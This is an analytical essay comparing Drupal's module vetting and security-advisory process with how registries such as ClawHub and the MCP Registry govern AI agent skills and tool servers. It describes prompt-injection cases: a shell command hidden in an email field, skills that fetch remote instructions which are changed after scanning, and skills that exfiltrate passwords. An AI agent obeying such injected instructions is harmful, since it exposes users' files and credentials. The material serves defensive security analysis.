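# Drupal's module ecosystem as a model for governing plugins and skills for AI agents

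## What Drupal modules, agent skills and tool servers are

Drupal is a free, open-source framework for building websites. It dates from 2001, and its users include government agencies, broadcasters and many smaller organisations. Every Drupal site starts from the same core software, and its owner adds features by installing modules. Volunteers and companies write these modules and publish them on the project's site, Drupal.org. When someone finds a security flaw in a module, a volunteer security team receives the report privately, helps the author prepare a fix and publishes a security advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and what site owners should do.

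AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and calling tools, and they now have third-party add-ons. Skills are packages of instructions, often with scripts. Tool servers are programs that offer an agent new functions. Plugins usually bundle the two. Users find and install many of these add-ons through registries, public catalogues that have grown very fast. Registry operators need a way to deal with bad entries, and Drupal's arrangement is a possible model.

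Drupal is only partly a good model for governing agent plugins and skills. A skill registry could copy its private reporting channel, its advisories and its practice of telling sites to uninstall modules with unfixed flaws. These measures suit the mistakes of honest authors, but they do much less against authors who intend harm, and they depend on people having time to read the reports. Drupal reviews a maintainer, a person with the right to change a module's code and publish releases, only once, and from then on it responds to reports. A maintainer who passes gets the vetted role, which is permission to opt projects into security advisory coverage. Under that coverage, Drupal commits to handling reported flaws in a module's stable releases privately and then announcing them. Drupal's team does not inspect each module or release before the public gets it, and the common belief that it does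 makes the model look stronger than it is.

### Contributed modules

A contributed module is a community-written package of code that extends a Drupal site and is hosted on Drupal.org. It is written in PHP, as Drupal is. Some modules are tiny, such as one that adds the new Saudi riyal symbol to a site's pages and text editor. Others add forms to a shop's checkout or control who can read protected content.

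A module's power doesn't depend on its size. When a site owner turns on a module, Drupal loads its PHP code alongside the core, and that code can normally do whatever the site itself can do. It can read and change the whole database, including user accounts, alter any file the web server can write to, and send data elsewhere. Drupal's permission settings control what visitors and editors can do through the site's pages, but they don't isolate one module's code from the rest. The currency-symbol module therefore runs with the same authority as the one that restricts access to the protected content.

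Drupal.org lists 55,847 modules. This figure counts listings regardless of quality or use, and includes one named EH Test whose description says to ignore it. The DropTimes' *W3Techs Data Shows About Half of Detected Drupal Sites on End-of-Life Versions* (2026) gives a count of 640,801 sites that reported to Drupal.org in the week beginning 16 August 2026. The true number of Drupal sites is higher by an unknown amount, because only sites that run Drupal's update-checking module send in data (Drupal.org, *Comparison by popularity*). About 42.8% of the reporting sites ran versions that the Drupal project had stopped maintaining, and Drupal 10, the most common version in that count, reaches its own end of life on 9 December 2026. An advisory protects only the sites whose owners can and do act on it, and this limit applies to any scheme that works by announcing fixes.

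### Agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification* sets out the common format, which requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, and the author may write anything below them. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The format does not require a version number, the author's name or an address for reporting flaws, though a registry may collect these itself.

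Agents load a skill in stages to save space in the model's context, the text the model can use at any moment. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). It loads the body of SKILL.md when a task seems to call for the skill, and opens the other files only as it needs them. *@skills* (2026) notes that installing a skill places its description permanently in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's messages. Text written by a stranger is therefore present in every conversation, including those that don't use the skill.

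Many skills also need outside software. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes dependency lists, which name the libraries a skill's scripts rely on, and setup scripts that install them. The host application (the program the agent runs in) does not run setup scripts automatically. But skill authors often also write setup steps into SKILL.md, such as a command that downloads a file from the web and immediately runs it, and an agent that reads such a step may carry it out.

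In March 2026, Li and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. They found executable code in 44.3% of them, and the rest were only text. A reviewer used to Drupal modules would find no program to inspect in a text-only skill, but the text can still direct an agent to delete files or send messages. How much damage it can do depends on the host. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that the same skill text can carry different capabilities in different deployments, because the host decides which tools the agent has and where they may run.

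Estimates of this ecosystem's size vary by source and date. Xiong and Zhang report 65,175 listings on ClawHub on 22 June 2026 and 68,096 on 14 July, more than Drupal's whole module catalogue. They reconstruct a March count of 33,399, while Li and colleagues report 48,682 for that month. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Xiong and Zhang's cutoff was 20 March and Li and colleagues give only the month. The June listings include 26,229 with a March creation date, or roughly 850 a day. At that rate, even a snapshot on the last day of March would explain only about 9,000 of the 15,000-skill difference, so the two teams probably also counted different things.

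Other collections overlap with ClawHub to an unknown degree. The registry skills.sh indexes skills in public GitHub repositories, and *@skills* counted 56,804 skill folders there in July 2026, an upper bound that includes copies. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examined 138,000 public SKILL.md files, many of them outside any registry. One contributor supplied 17,284 of them, equal to almost a third of everything on Drupal's module list. At least 14.4% of the skills were explicitly marked as coming from an AI model. In an ecosystem with a few prolific authors, vetting each author once would take little work, but each approval would cover a great deal of material.

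### Tool servers

A tool server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as a search function or a way to update an online shop. Most follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched in 2024. Under MCP, a host application such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opens a separate connection to each server. A local server runs on the user's machine and typically serves one connection, while a remote server runs on someone else's machine and typically serves many. Anyone can run a server without listing it in a catalogue, so the total is hard to count.

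Each tool has a name and a plain-language description, which the model uses to choose which tool to call. The call is a short structured message. In a sample on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), it contains the tool name "search" and one argument, "otters". The server runs the tool and returns the result to the host, which passes it to the model.

The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. It adds that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but "should" marks a recommendation in technical standards, so a host that skips the approval step still conforms. Users also tend to connect several servers at once. According to a post on tool annotations from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the risk then depends on the whole session, since one server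 may supply private data, another may bring in untrusted text and a third may be able to send information out. Inspecting each server separately would miss that combination.

A Drupal module's files stay as they are on a site until the owner updates them, whereas the operator of a remote server can change its behaviour at any moment. Since November 2026, operators have been able to change written instructions in the same way. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which servers publish skills alongside their tools. Those skills update with the server, and users have nothing separate to install. This saves users some work but removes the step at which a careful user might have compared the new version with the old.

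### From a request to a script and back

Suppose a user has installed a calculator skill and asks an agent for 15 percent of 2,340. The model matches the question to the skill's description, which is already in its context, and loads SKILL.md. The file documents the command `python3 scripts/calc.py eval "<expression>"`, which is of a kind that Li and colleagues give as typical. The model replaces the placeholder in angle brackets with `0.15 * 2340`.

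The host then passes the finished command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the script runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges. If the user can read a folder of tax returns, so can the script. The script prints 351. The host adds everything the script prints, including error messages, to the model's context, and the model uses it to write its answer.

Li and colleagues note that with an ordinary software library, a developer writes and reviews the calls. In the calculator example, the model wrote the call while the user waited, and no person saw the command before it ran unless the host required approval. Whatever the script prints also becomes part of the model's input. If a script prints a password, perhaps for debugging, a later attack on the same conversation can obtain it.

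### Flaws, attacks and disclosure

An attacker can use the same path for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. Li and colleagues give the example of a travel skill that tells the agent to fill in a city. An attacker sends a travel-approval email with a shell command in the destination field, the agent copies the field into its own command, and the shell executes the attacker's part.

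In that example the shell acts before the skill starts, so the attack would succeed even against a perfectly written skill, and an advisory about the skill would not fix the problem. The real skill behind the example did have a flaw. One of its scripts inserted the agent's arguments unchecked into shell commands at nine places, which makes the skill a vulnerable extension, meaning one whose honest author left an exploitable flaw. However, the commands in its SKILL.md bypassed that script. An existing flaw is reachable only if an attacker's input can trigger it in actual use.

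A malicious extension is one whose author intends harm, such as a weather skill that also copies the user's saved passwords to its author's server. Whether the author intends harm determines how a registry should handle a report. The registry can privately warn an honest author, who can usually help with a fix, but the same warning would alert a malicious author that somebody has noticed. Intent is hard to judge from an extension's files, so Li and colleagues classed a skill as malware if it showed at least two of eight observable signs, including disguised code and instructions telling the agent to keep something secret.

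A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same publicly known flaw. CVE-2018-7600, for example, is a 2018 flaw in Drupal's core that let strangers take over a site. Coordinated disclosure means keeping a reported flaw secret until a fix can be released with the announcement. Someone who finds a flaw in a Drupal module, for instance, tells only the security team until the fixed release is out. The team asks reporters for this confidentiality on Drupal.org's *Drupal Security Team* page.

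### What different kinds of evidence can show

A registry's written rules establish what its operators have promised. Checking whether they keep those promises requires records, such as lists of advisories and queues of waiting applications, which show how much work people did and how long it took but not the flaws that nobody reported. An argument from design can identify an attack that a process would miss even if everyone followed it, and a documented incident proves that an attack is possible. Neither shows how often such attacks occur, since a reported incident may be the only one or one of hundreds.

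Rates come from scans of whole registries and need careful reading, because a scanner counts patterns in files. Li and colleagues' scan flagged 848 skills for code that might let an agent's input run as a command. After reading every case, they upheld 315. Publicly visible signals are even weaker evidence. Xiong and Zhang caution that a star on a listing does not show that anyone inspected the skill.

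To find out where injected commands ran, Li and colleagues reran each skill that their test attacks had exploited, once with a tool that passes commands through a shell and once with a tool that starts programs directly. Attacks that worked only with the first tool must have depended on the shell. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the comparison is better evidence about the mechanism than about how often the same email would work on a current agent.

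## How Drupal vets maintainers and handles reported flaws

Anyone with a confirmed account on Drupal.org can publish a module there without having the code approved first. The author accepts an agreement on using Git, the version-control system that holds Drupal's code, then creates a project and starts making releases. Each person must accept the agreement from their own account because it has legal implications, according to *Managing Git access and access to opt into security advisory coverage*.

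Until March 2017, newcomers had to pass a review before publishing a full project. Drupal then began requiring the review only for security advisory coverage. Under the rules in *Goodbye project applications, hello security advisory opt-in*, an author who skips the review can still "make releases that anyone can use". Site owners see a warning on the project's page and in their update information that the module has no coverage.

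### One code sample per person

An author who wants coverage applies for the vetted role by opening an issue in a public queue and naming one project as a code sample. Reviewers use the sample to judge the applicant's understanding of secure code, Drupal's coding standards and its programming interfaces. *Apply for the permission to opt into security advisory coverage* states that "the focus of the application is not the project", so the applicant must have written most of the sample, and a colleague cannot apply with the same code.

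The sample must contain enough PHP to judge. A module with a single short function is too small, and under the *Application checklist* reviewers refuse projects that contain only text files, documents, images or code in other languages. An author whose only work was a text-only agent skill would therefore have nothing to submit. Automated tools find style errors and some common security mistakes, and reviewers then read the code line by line to check whether it uses Drupal's interfaces properly. Reviewers require the applicant to fix any security problems they find, but they don't try to clear the project of bugs.

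Anyone may review applications for security advisory coverage. The guide for volunteers, *How to review security advisory coverage applications*, gives security and licensing high priority, but its ultimate goal is to bring in new contributors. Under the guide, reviewers should be supportive and keep their expectations low, since an applicant may be new to programming or to English. Volunteers are scarce, and weeks can pass between reviews. Applicants can move up the queue by reviewing three other applications, so some reviewers have not yet passed the review themselves.

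A project moderator, a volunteer with a long record of reviewing applications, makes the final decision and can do so alone. The moderator checks the quality of the reviews, ticks a box on the applicant's account and closes the application. The checklist rules out shared accounts and duplicate applications, but its account checks don't establish who the applicant is.

The role then applies to every project the person has created or will create. Someone could pass with a small, tidy module and later opt in a much larger one that no reviewer has seen. The review is a reasonable way to check whether a programmer knows how to avoid common mistakes, but it gives little protection against a competent programmer with bad intentions, who can submit good code for review.

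### What coverage includes and leaves out

A maintainer with the vetted role must still opt each project in to security advisory coverage separately. The *Security advisory process and permissions policy* requires the project to be a full project (Drupal also hosts experimental "sandbox" projects), to have no known security issues, and to be at least ten days old. The security team occasionally shortens the wait, for instance when the code is a copy of a project that already has coverage. Once a project is opted in, a grey shield appears on its page, and only the security team can withdraw coverage. Drupal opted in all projects created before March 2017 as a group, so the shield on an older module does not show that its maintainer chose coverage.

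Coverage extends only to stable releases in branches that both Drupal core and the maintainer still support. Version 2.1.0 of a module would qualify, but 2.1.0-beta3 would not, even if thousands of sites ran it. The team ignores popularity to keep the rule simple. In August 2026, it published an advisory for Screenshot, a module that 24 sites reported using, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Team Marks 16 Contributed Projects Unsupported in Ten Weeks* (2026).

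The Drupal Security Team's coverage also excludes external libraries, even when a module cannot work without one. The team does cover libraries included in the Drupal core download, because Drupal.org hosts those copies. After attackers compromised packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, the team repeated that site owners are responsible for monitoring third-party libraries. In a skill registry, the same exclusion would leave out the libraries that many skills depend on.

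The team also issues no advisory for a flaw that an attacker can exploit only with certain powerful permissions, such as those to administer users, modules or site configuration. The team reasons that someone with such a permission can already take over the site, so the flaw adds no meaningful risk. That reasoning holds for a human administrator acting deliberately, but not for an agent with administrator rights that follows instructions from a prompt injection.

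The team may decide to have a covered flaw fixed in public, without an advisory. It considers how complex the attack is and whether another module could make it possible. For example, a module that displays usernames unsafely may be harmless on its own, because Drupal core rejects usernames that contain script code. But a second module that imports accounts from elsewhere could let such a name through, and the team has handled flaws of this kind privately.

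Since July 2023 the team has also been allowed to treat core flaws in the lower three of its five severity bands as ordinary public bugs. These are typically minor information leaks or ways to slow a site down. An October 2024 clarification to the Drupal Security Team's *PSA-2023-07-12* (2023) extended this to contributed modules "in some cases". Drupal's advisories therefore cover fewer flaws than the team knew about.

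### From a private report to a Wednesday release

A person who finds a flaw in a module clicks "Report a security vulnerability" on the module's page, which opens a private issue. In July 2026 Drupal moved these issues from a separate site to the GitLab server that hosts its code. The DropTimes' *Drupal.org Completes Security Issue Migration to GitLab* (2026) reports that automated tests now run on proposed security fixes for contributed modules, which was impossible on the old site.

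Until the move to GitLab, security team members filtered out invalid reports before bringing in the maintainer. When drumm proposed the change in *Support confidential issues in git.drupalcode.org for security team triage*, he pointed out that maintainers on GitLab see confidential issues for their project immediately. This lets honest maintainers start work sooner, but it also alerts malicious ones before any team member has read the report.

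One team member is on duty each week to check new reports. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, describes hundreds of inbound requests. According to *How a Security Issue goes from Initial Report to Security Advisory*, the duty member confirms that the flaw is real, that it affects a stable release, that Drupal.org hosts the code and that exploiting it takes no advanced permission. If in doubt, the member asks the maintainers. One person on the team then handles the report until the advisory is out, and members limit how many reports they take on at once.

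In *Contacted by the Security Team. Now what?*, Drupal asks maintainers to investigate the report, search the module for similar mistakes, prepare a fix in private and draft the advisory. Security Team members answer questions and review the work, but they generally don't write the fix. Maintainers have two weeks from first contact to respond and show progress on the code. The instructions set no deadline for finishing the fix, and the team may move faster if the flaw is severe, many sites use the module or the reporter has announced a publication date.

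Drupal publishes security releases on Wednesdays and avoids major holidays, so site owners know when to be ready. The maintainer adds the fix to the public code on the Tuesday before, preferably after 17:00 UTC, with a description that doesn't draw attention to it, such as the security team's example, "Fixed sanitization of output in overview table". Automated tests that would show an attacker how to exploit the flaw stay out of the public code for a few weeks. The new release remains hidden until a team member publishes it together with the advisory. Anyone who watches the public code and recognises the fix can still learn of the flaw up to a day before site owners do.

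The Drupal Security Team sometimes gives notice on the Monday before a release if attackers could easily automate attacks on the flaw. It did so in *PSA-2026-05-18* (2026), two days before a core release, and also promised patches for two versions it no longer supported. Maintainers occasionally publish a fix too early, by accident or because they don't know the rules. The team then normally issues the advisory the following Wednesday.

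### When the maintainer does not respond

If a maintainer stays silent or work stalls, the team can publish an advisory telling sites to uninstall the module. Under *Marking a project as unsupported for security reasons*, a team member flags the insecure releases, puts a warning on the project's page, removes the maintainers and transfers the project to a placeholder account. The team may also take away a silent maintainer's vetted role. Sometimes a team member adopts the module and fixes it instead.

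In December 2025, the maintainers of Disable Login Page, a module that hides a site's login form, released a fix for a flaw that let users with valid passwords get around the restriction. On 29 July 2026, the security team declared every version unsupported because of an unfixed problem, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Advisories Require One Update and Two Uninstalls* (2026). The July advisory did not describe the flaw, so site owners could not judge whether their own setup was at risk.

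*Becoming primary maintainer of a project that is unsupported for security reasons* requires a volunteer who wants to take over an unsupported module to have the vetted role, submit a patch and promise to respond to future security reports. The volunteer can't see the private report at first and has to look for the flaw in the code. If they can't find it, they may submit some other security improvement to show that they understand the module. The team suggests finishing within 30 days of the advisory. After that, the team may publish the details of the flaw, which would put sites that ignored the instruction to uninstall the module in more danger.

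Deleting a module from a live site can break pages that depend on it, and the team acknowledges that this status causes problems for site owners.

### The 25-point risk score

Every advisory includes a risk score to help site owners decide how quickly to act. Drupal based the score on a system from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Security risk levels defined* lists the current point values:

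| Metric | Question | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AC, access complexity | How hard is the attack to carry out? | None 4, Basic 2, Complex 1 |
| A, authentication | What privileges does the attacker need? | None 4, User 2, Admin 1 |
| CI, confidentiality impact | How much private data can the attacker read? | All 5, Some 3, None 0 |
| II, integrity impact | How much data can the attacker change? | All 5, Some 3, None 0 |
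| E, exploit | Is there a known way to exploit it? | Exploit 4, Proof 2, Theoretical 1 |
| TD, target distribution | Which configurations are open to attack? | All 3, Default 2, Uncommon 1 |

A total score of 0 to 4 is rated Not Critical, 5 to 9 Less Critical, 10 to 14 Moderately Critical, 15 to 19 Critical, and 20 to 25 Highly Critical. Four of the metrics give at least one point each, so no flaw can score below 4. Only a flaw that neither exposes nor changes data can be rated Not Critical.

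The Drupal Security Team's *Drupal core* (2026), an advisory of 15 July, concerns a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker use a site to run a script in another visitor's browser. The flaw's published code, or vector, is AC:Basic/A:User/CI:Some/II:Some/E:Theoretical/TD:All, which scores 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 14 points, the top of the Moderately Critical band. An advisory's score can go out of date within hours. If somebody published a method for exploiting this flaw, the fifth metric would rise from 1 to 2 and the total to 15, which is Critical.

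Unsupported modules all get the same vector, AC:Complex/A:Admin/CI:All/II:All/E:Theoretical/TD:All, whatever the original report described. Its values add up to 16 (1 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 3), which is rated Critical. The DropTimes explains that the team may not have finished investigating such a module, so it assumes a fairly serious problem. Since every unsupported module gets "A:Admin", site owners can't infer from it that only an administrator can exploit the flaw.

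The score has no metric for availability, meaning whether the site stays up. A flaw that let any visitor knock any Drupal site offline with a single request, but had no public exploit yet, would get 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 12 points, low enough for the team to handle it in public. A registry for agent extensions could use a short published formula too, but it would have to choose its own metrics, because Drupal's six don't cover risks such as what an agent might do with a user's email account or money.

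### How releases reach a site

A maintainer makes an ordinary release by marking a version in the project's code, which Drupal.org then packages for download. Site owners usually fetch it with Composer, PHP's standard installation tool, which also downloads the libraries the module needs. The security team publishes a release by hand only when the maintainer has labelled it a security update.

Drupal has spent several years adding signatures to this process, using a specification called The Update Framework (TUF). In the design in DrupalCon's *Supply Chain Security in Drupal and Composer* (2024), a server called Rugged sits beside Drupal's package server and signs a description of each package, and a Composer plugin on each site checks that the download matches it. Rugged keeps its signing keys isolated from the rest of the system, according to Drumm, Lehnen and Gervais's *Supply Chain Security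 in Drupal and Composer* (2026).

These checks would detect tampering with a module between Drupal.org and the site, but not harmful code that a maintainer published, because Drupal.org would sign that release like any other.

Site owners have to enable the checks themselves. Under the test instructions from ergonlogic, in *[PP-1] Manually test TUF-enabled Composer projects*, they install the plugin, download a starting set of trusted keys and enable protection for two package sources. The second source is a mirror that carries Drupal core. *Using packagist-signed.drupalcode.org* described this mirror in May 2025 as new and in need of testing. Libraries from Packagist, the main public registry for PHP, remain unchecked after these steps.

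The software is also unfinished. OSTIF's *PHP-TUF Audit Complete!* announced that outside specialists audited both the signing server and the library that checks signatures, but PHP-TUF still warns that its plugin is a pre-release, not a complete or secure implementation. phenaproxima opened a proposal to make the plugin mandatory for Drupal's built-in package manager, but testers found the plugin used far too much memory even on basic sites. Developers have since worked on that problem, but the proposal is still marked postponed.

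### How projects change hands

When maintainers lose interest, change jobs or die, other people need a way to take over their modules. A volunteer first posts an offer in the module's own issue queue and waits 14 days. If no maintainer answers, the volunteer moves the offer to a central queue, where project moderators normally write to the maintainers and wait another 14 days. The moderators can then hand over the project. They skip the second wait if the maintainers have clearly left Drupal, so a takeover can happen with only 14 days' notice.

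For a project with coverage, moderators accept only people who hold the vetted role. However, according to *How to become project owner, maintainer, or co-maintainer*, existing maintainers can give access to someone without the role, and the project keeps its coverage. The shield therefore does not guarantee that the person who made the latest release ever passed a review.

Members of the Project Update Working Group can also take maintainer rights to make a neglected module work with a new version of Drupal, but they must give up those rights within 14 days.

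In 2024 the developer cmlara called module adoption a supply-chain risk, a way to reach many sites by corrupting software they already trust. An attacker who adopts an old module gets its users immediately instead of having to attract them to a new one. Site owners have few ways to notice the change of maintainer, and automatic updates would install the new maintainer's code without anyone looking at it.

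One of the moderators who oversee adoption, gisle, replied that they knew of no attack through adoption in the many years Drupal had allowed it. In a well-known attack on WordPress, the intruders did not need a transfer of ownership because they had broken into a trusted plugin supplier's website. gisle also argued that banning adoption would achieve little, because anyone can copy an abandoned module, add malicious code and advertise the copy as a replacement. Other participants objected that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. The lack of known attacks is some evidence that adoption is safe, but a careful attacker's takeover would look like any other and could go unnoticed.

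A case in 2025 showed how easily maintainers give access away. bramdriesen, a provisional member of the security team, reported that employees of Tata Consultancy Services, a large IT company, were posting near-identical requests to become co-maintainers. Most had little or no record of work on Drupal.org. Maintainers had granted access on at least 14 modules, though two later withdrew it. One employee who already had access approved a colleague's request that named the wrong module.

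Nobody in the discussion reported malicious code. The employees' mentor apologised for any breach of the guidelines and said the aim was to help with neglected modules. One maintainer who had accepted an offer said he had looked into the applicant first and was watching the changes. The Drupal Association, the non-profit that runs Drupal.org, sent a formal warning. Participants disagreed about whether it could overrule a maintainer's choice of colleagues.

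A security team member proposed requiring applicants to list earlier contributions, perhaps at least five, which the rules now only recommend. This would stop people who send the same message to dozens of projects, but an attacker could make five small fixes in an afternoon. Two older proposals, both still open in autumn 2026, would go further. One would end adoption altogether, and the other would require applicants for the vetted role to confirm their identity in person. An identity check would make it harder for an attacker to return under a new name, but it would also exclude honest volunteers who can't travel to meet a verifier.

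## How agent skill and tool registries vet submissions

ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, scans every new release before listing it, and Drupal has no comparable check. But when a researcher finds a security flaw in an honest author's skill, ClawHub refers the researcher to the author and takes no part in the repair, whereas Drupal's security team would coordinate it. The official MCP Registry, a catalogue of tool servers, checks who controls a server's name and leaves code scanning to others.

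### How ClawHub's rules changed in 2026

An early version of ClawHub's rules let anyone publish skills if their GitHub account was at least a week old, and relied on users to report bad ones. OpenClaw later acknowledged that attackers immediately tried to publish skills containing known malware.

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would check skills with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files for malware. ClawHub packed each skill into an archive and looked up its hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) in VirusTotal's database. ClawHub uploaded the archive if VirusTotal had no AI analysis of it. A Gemini model then read SKILL.md and the files it referred to, checking for code that downloaded other programs or used sensitive data, and for text that might push an agent into unsafe behaviour.

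ClawHub approved skills that the scan classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also promised to rescan all active skills every day. The scan ran after publication, so users may have briefly been able to install a malicious skill before the result arrived. OpenClaw warned that the scan would miss some attacks, because harmful instructions in ordinary language don't match any virus signature. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked.

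OpenClaw also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, look for risks specific to agents, such as a skill that claims to summarise a user's logs but sends them to someone else. In June 2026, OpenClaw described a fuller check that every new version had to pass before publication. Codex received the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, ClawHub's own search for dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for agent skills. In a final step called ClawScan, Codex weighed these results together with the skill's origin and moderation history, then gave a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

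ClawHub needed a way to combine the scanners' results because they rarely agreed. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 of 67,453 cases. By then ClawHub was running the whole process on thousands of publications a day. Drupal's volunteer reviewers could not have kept up with that volume, even if there had been far more of them.

The June change also gave each skill a Skill Card, a short record of the skill's publisher, capabilities, origin and ClawScan results. ClawHub fills in the card from its own checks instead of copying the publisher's description.

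By November, ClawHub had added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a skill's public audit page now combines SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's risk analysis, with no separate entry for VirusTotal. A.I.G can't yet inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub is refusing all skills that contain them until Tencent releases a fix. This rule blocks some harmless skills, but it stops authors from hiding code in a format the scanner can't read.

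### From upload to listing

A publisher uploads a skill to ClawHub from the command line under an owner name, either their own or an organisation's. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub confirms that the publisher's access token has rights to that name and validates the version number and files. It then holds the release as pending while automated checks run on those exact files. Nobody can find or install a pending release through ClawHub's normal public pages. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub does not publish the release.

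Later versions on ClawHub go through the same process. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each version is a permanent record, so a publisher can't quietly alter one that has passed. On Drupal.org, a maintainer who passed the review years ago can publish a new stable release without anyone checking it. ClawHub's stricter process might catch a trusted author who turned malicious or lost control of an account.

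ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's contents fit its stated purpose. A skill that publishes blog posts needs access to the user's account, and ClawHub does not count that access as evidence of bad intent. It might still give the skill a medium risk level and a "Review" status, which means users should read the findings before installing. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Warn" means users should be extra cautious, and "Malicious" means they should not install the skill. The risk level measures how much power a skill has when it works as intended. Drupal's 25-point score instead rates a known flaw, so a powerful module has no score until someone reports a problem.

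ClawHub also examines plugins, and additionally runs a tool called Plugin Inspector on each one after acceptance and again every night, though its findings never block a release. In February, OpenClaw promised daily rescans of skills, but its November documentation on publishing, audits and moderation doesn't mention them. Rescanning matters because a new scanner may detect an attack that an older one missed.

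Some skills reach users without a finished ClawHub scan. According to OpenClaw's command-line guide, *Skills CLI*, users can install skills from a Git repository or a local folder. They can also install skills.sh listings through ClawHub, which labels them "Not scanned by ClawHub". For some skills hosted on GitHub, users can add `--force-install` to install them while a scan is still running. OpenClaw also skips its install-time check for skills from official publishers, so an attacker who took over an official publisher's account would not have to pass that check.

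Scanning every version also fails when the harmful part lies outside the files. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security firm built a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill passed the checks of popular marketplaces, the firm changed what the address returned. The skill's files stayed the same, so a registry that scanned only new releases had nothing new to scan. Hoppe confirmed parts of the story from traces on GitHub, but other parts rest on the account of the firm, which sells security products.

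### Who owns a name

ClawHub links publishers to their GitHub accounts, which proves that they control the account but not who they are. A plugin's scope, the first part of its name, must match its owner, so only publishers with access to the `@openclaw` account should be able to publish `@openclaw/dronzer`. ClawHub also refuses topic labels such as "official", "verified" and "audited" on skills, since an author could use them to suggest an approval that nobody gave.

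The rule on scopes did not always work. In June 2026, researchers at Manifold reported 23 plugins with official-looking scopes, including `@openclaw/fiat-wallet`, which an outside account had published. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that ClawHub had enforced its ownership check unevenly. ClawHub removed the plugins from public view within two days of the report, according to VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. It also created a process for rightful owners to claim their names.

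To claim a listing on ClawHub, a person opens a public issue with evidence, such as control of a matching GitHub organisation, and staff decide whether to transfer, rename or hide the listing. OpenClaw accepts claims where the present owner is inactive or can't be reached. For abandoned modules, Drupal asks whether a volunteer is willing to maintain the project and does not require any earlier connection with it. On ClawHub, an offer to maintain an abandoned skill would not give a stranger a claim to it, so fewer attackers could reach the skill's users this way, but honest volunteers would also find it harder to rescue the skill under its existing name.

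ClawHub lets owners transfer plugins, but the person making the transfer normally needs administrator rights over both the old owner and the new one. A scoped plugin can move only to the publisher whose name matches its scope. Skills have a separate transfer procedure, in which the recipient normally has to accept.

Attackers can also steal a publisher's token. To reduce this risk, OpenClaw lets plugin authors publish some releases from a chosen GitHub repository and workflow (an automated job) without storing a long-lived ClawHub token there. The first release still needs ordinary authentication, as do releases that an author triggers by adding a version tag to the code.

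### Reports, bans and installed copies

Any signed-in user can report a skill or plugin for malicious content, impersonation, suspicious installation steps or misleading information. Moderators can hide the listing, block downloads or ban the publisher. Besides malware, OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits installation commands that download a file and immediately run it without giving users a clear way to review it first, a pattern Li and colleagues found in many skills. Authors also may not flood the registry with near-identical entries, though ClawHub allows large catalogues whose entries are distinct, maintained and in real use.

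ClawHub automates some of this enforcement. It checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can automatically warn those above a set threshold. If a publisher is still above the threshold after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without waiting for a moderator, under the rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. ClawHub does not guarantee a warning in cases of obvious abuse. Weaker signals don't trigger automatic action, and banned users can appeal.

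A publisher whose release ClawHub has blocked as malicious can download the scan results, change the release and submit it under a new version number. Scanners make mistakes, so the results are useful to honest authors, but malicious authors can also use them to learn what to disguise next time. ClawHub's rules forbid authors to keep uploading blocked content without fixing it, but an author who hides the problem from the scanner will appear to have complied.

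Blocking a release protects future users better than existing ones. OpenClaw refuses to install or update to malicious community releases, but a user who already has one must remove it with `clawhub uninstall`. Users can run `openclaw skills verify` to look up ClawHub's current record for their installed version, but they have to remember to run it or set up a script that does. Drupal's update module checks for insecure releases on a schedule and warns the site's administrators. Neither system removes the code by itself. OpenClaw deleted the listings for the five skills that Unit 42 reported and banned the accounts, but anyone who had installed one of the skills would still have needed to remove their copy.

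### The official MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched its registry as a preview in September 2025, and it was still in preview in July 2026. Each entry describes a tool server and gives its location. The code for a local server is normally in a package registry such as npm, PyPI (the main registry for Python) or Docker Hub.

Anyone can publish an entry after proving control of the name it uses. A developer with the GitHub username alice can log in through GitHub and publish under `io.github.alice/`. Companies can instead prove control of a web domain by adding a DNS record or placing a file on its website. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name, and ordinary membership is no longer enough, according to Model Context Protocol. Under the older rule, any member of a large organisation could have published a server in its name.

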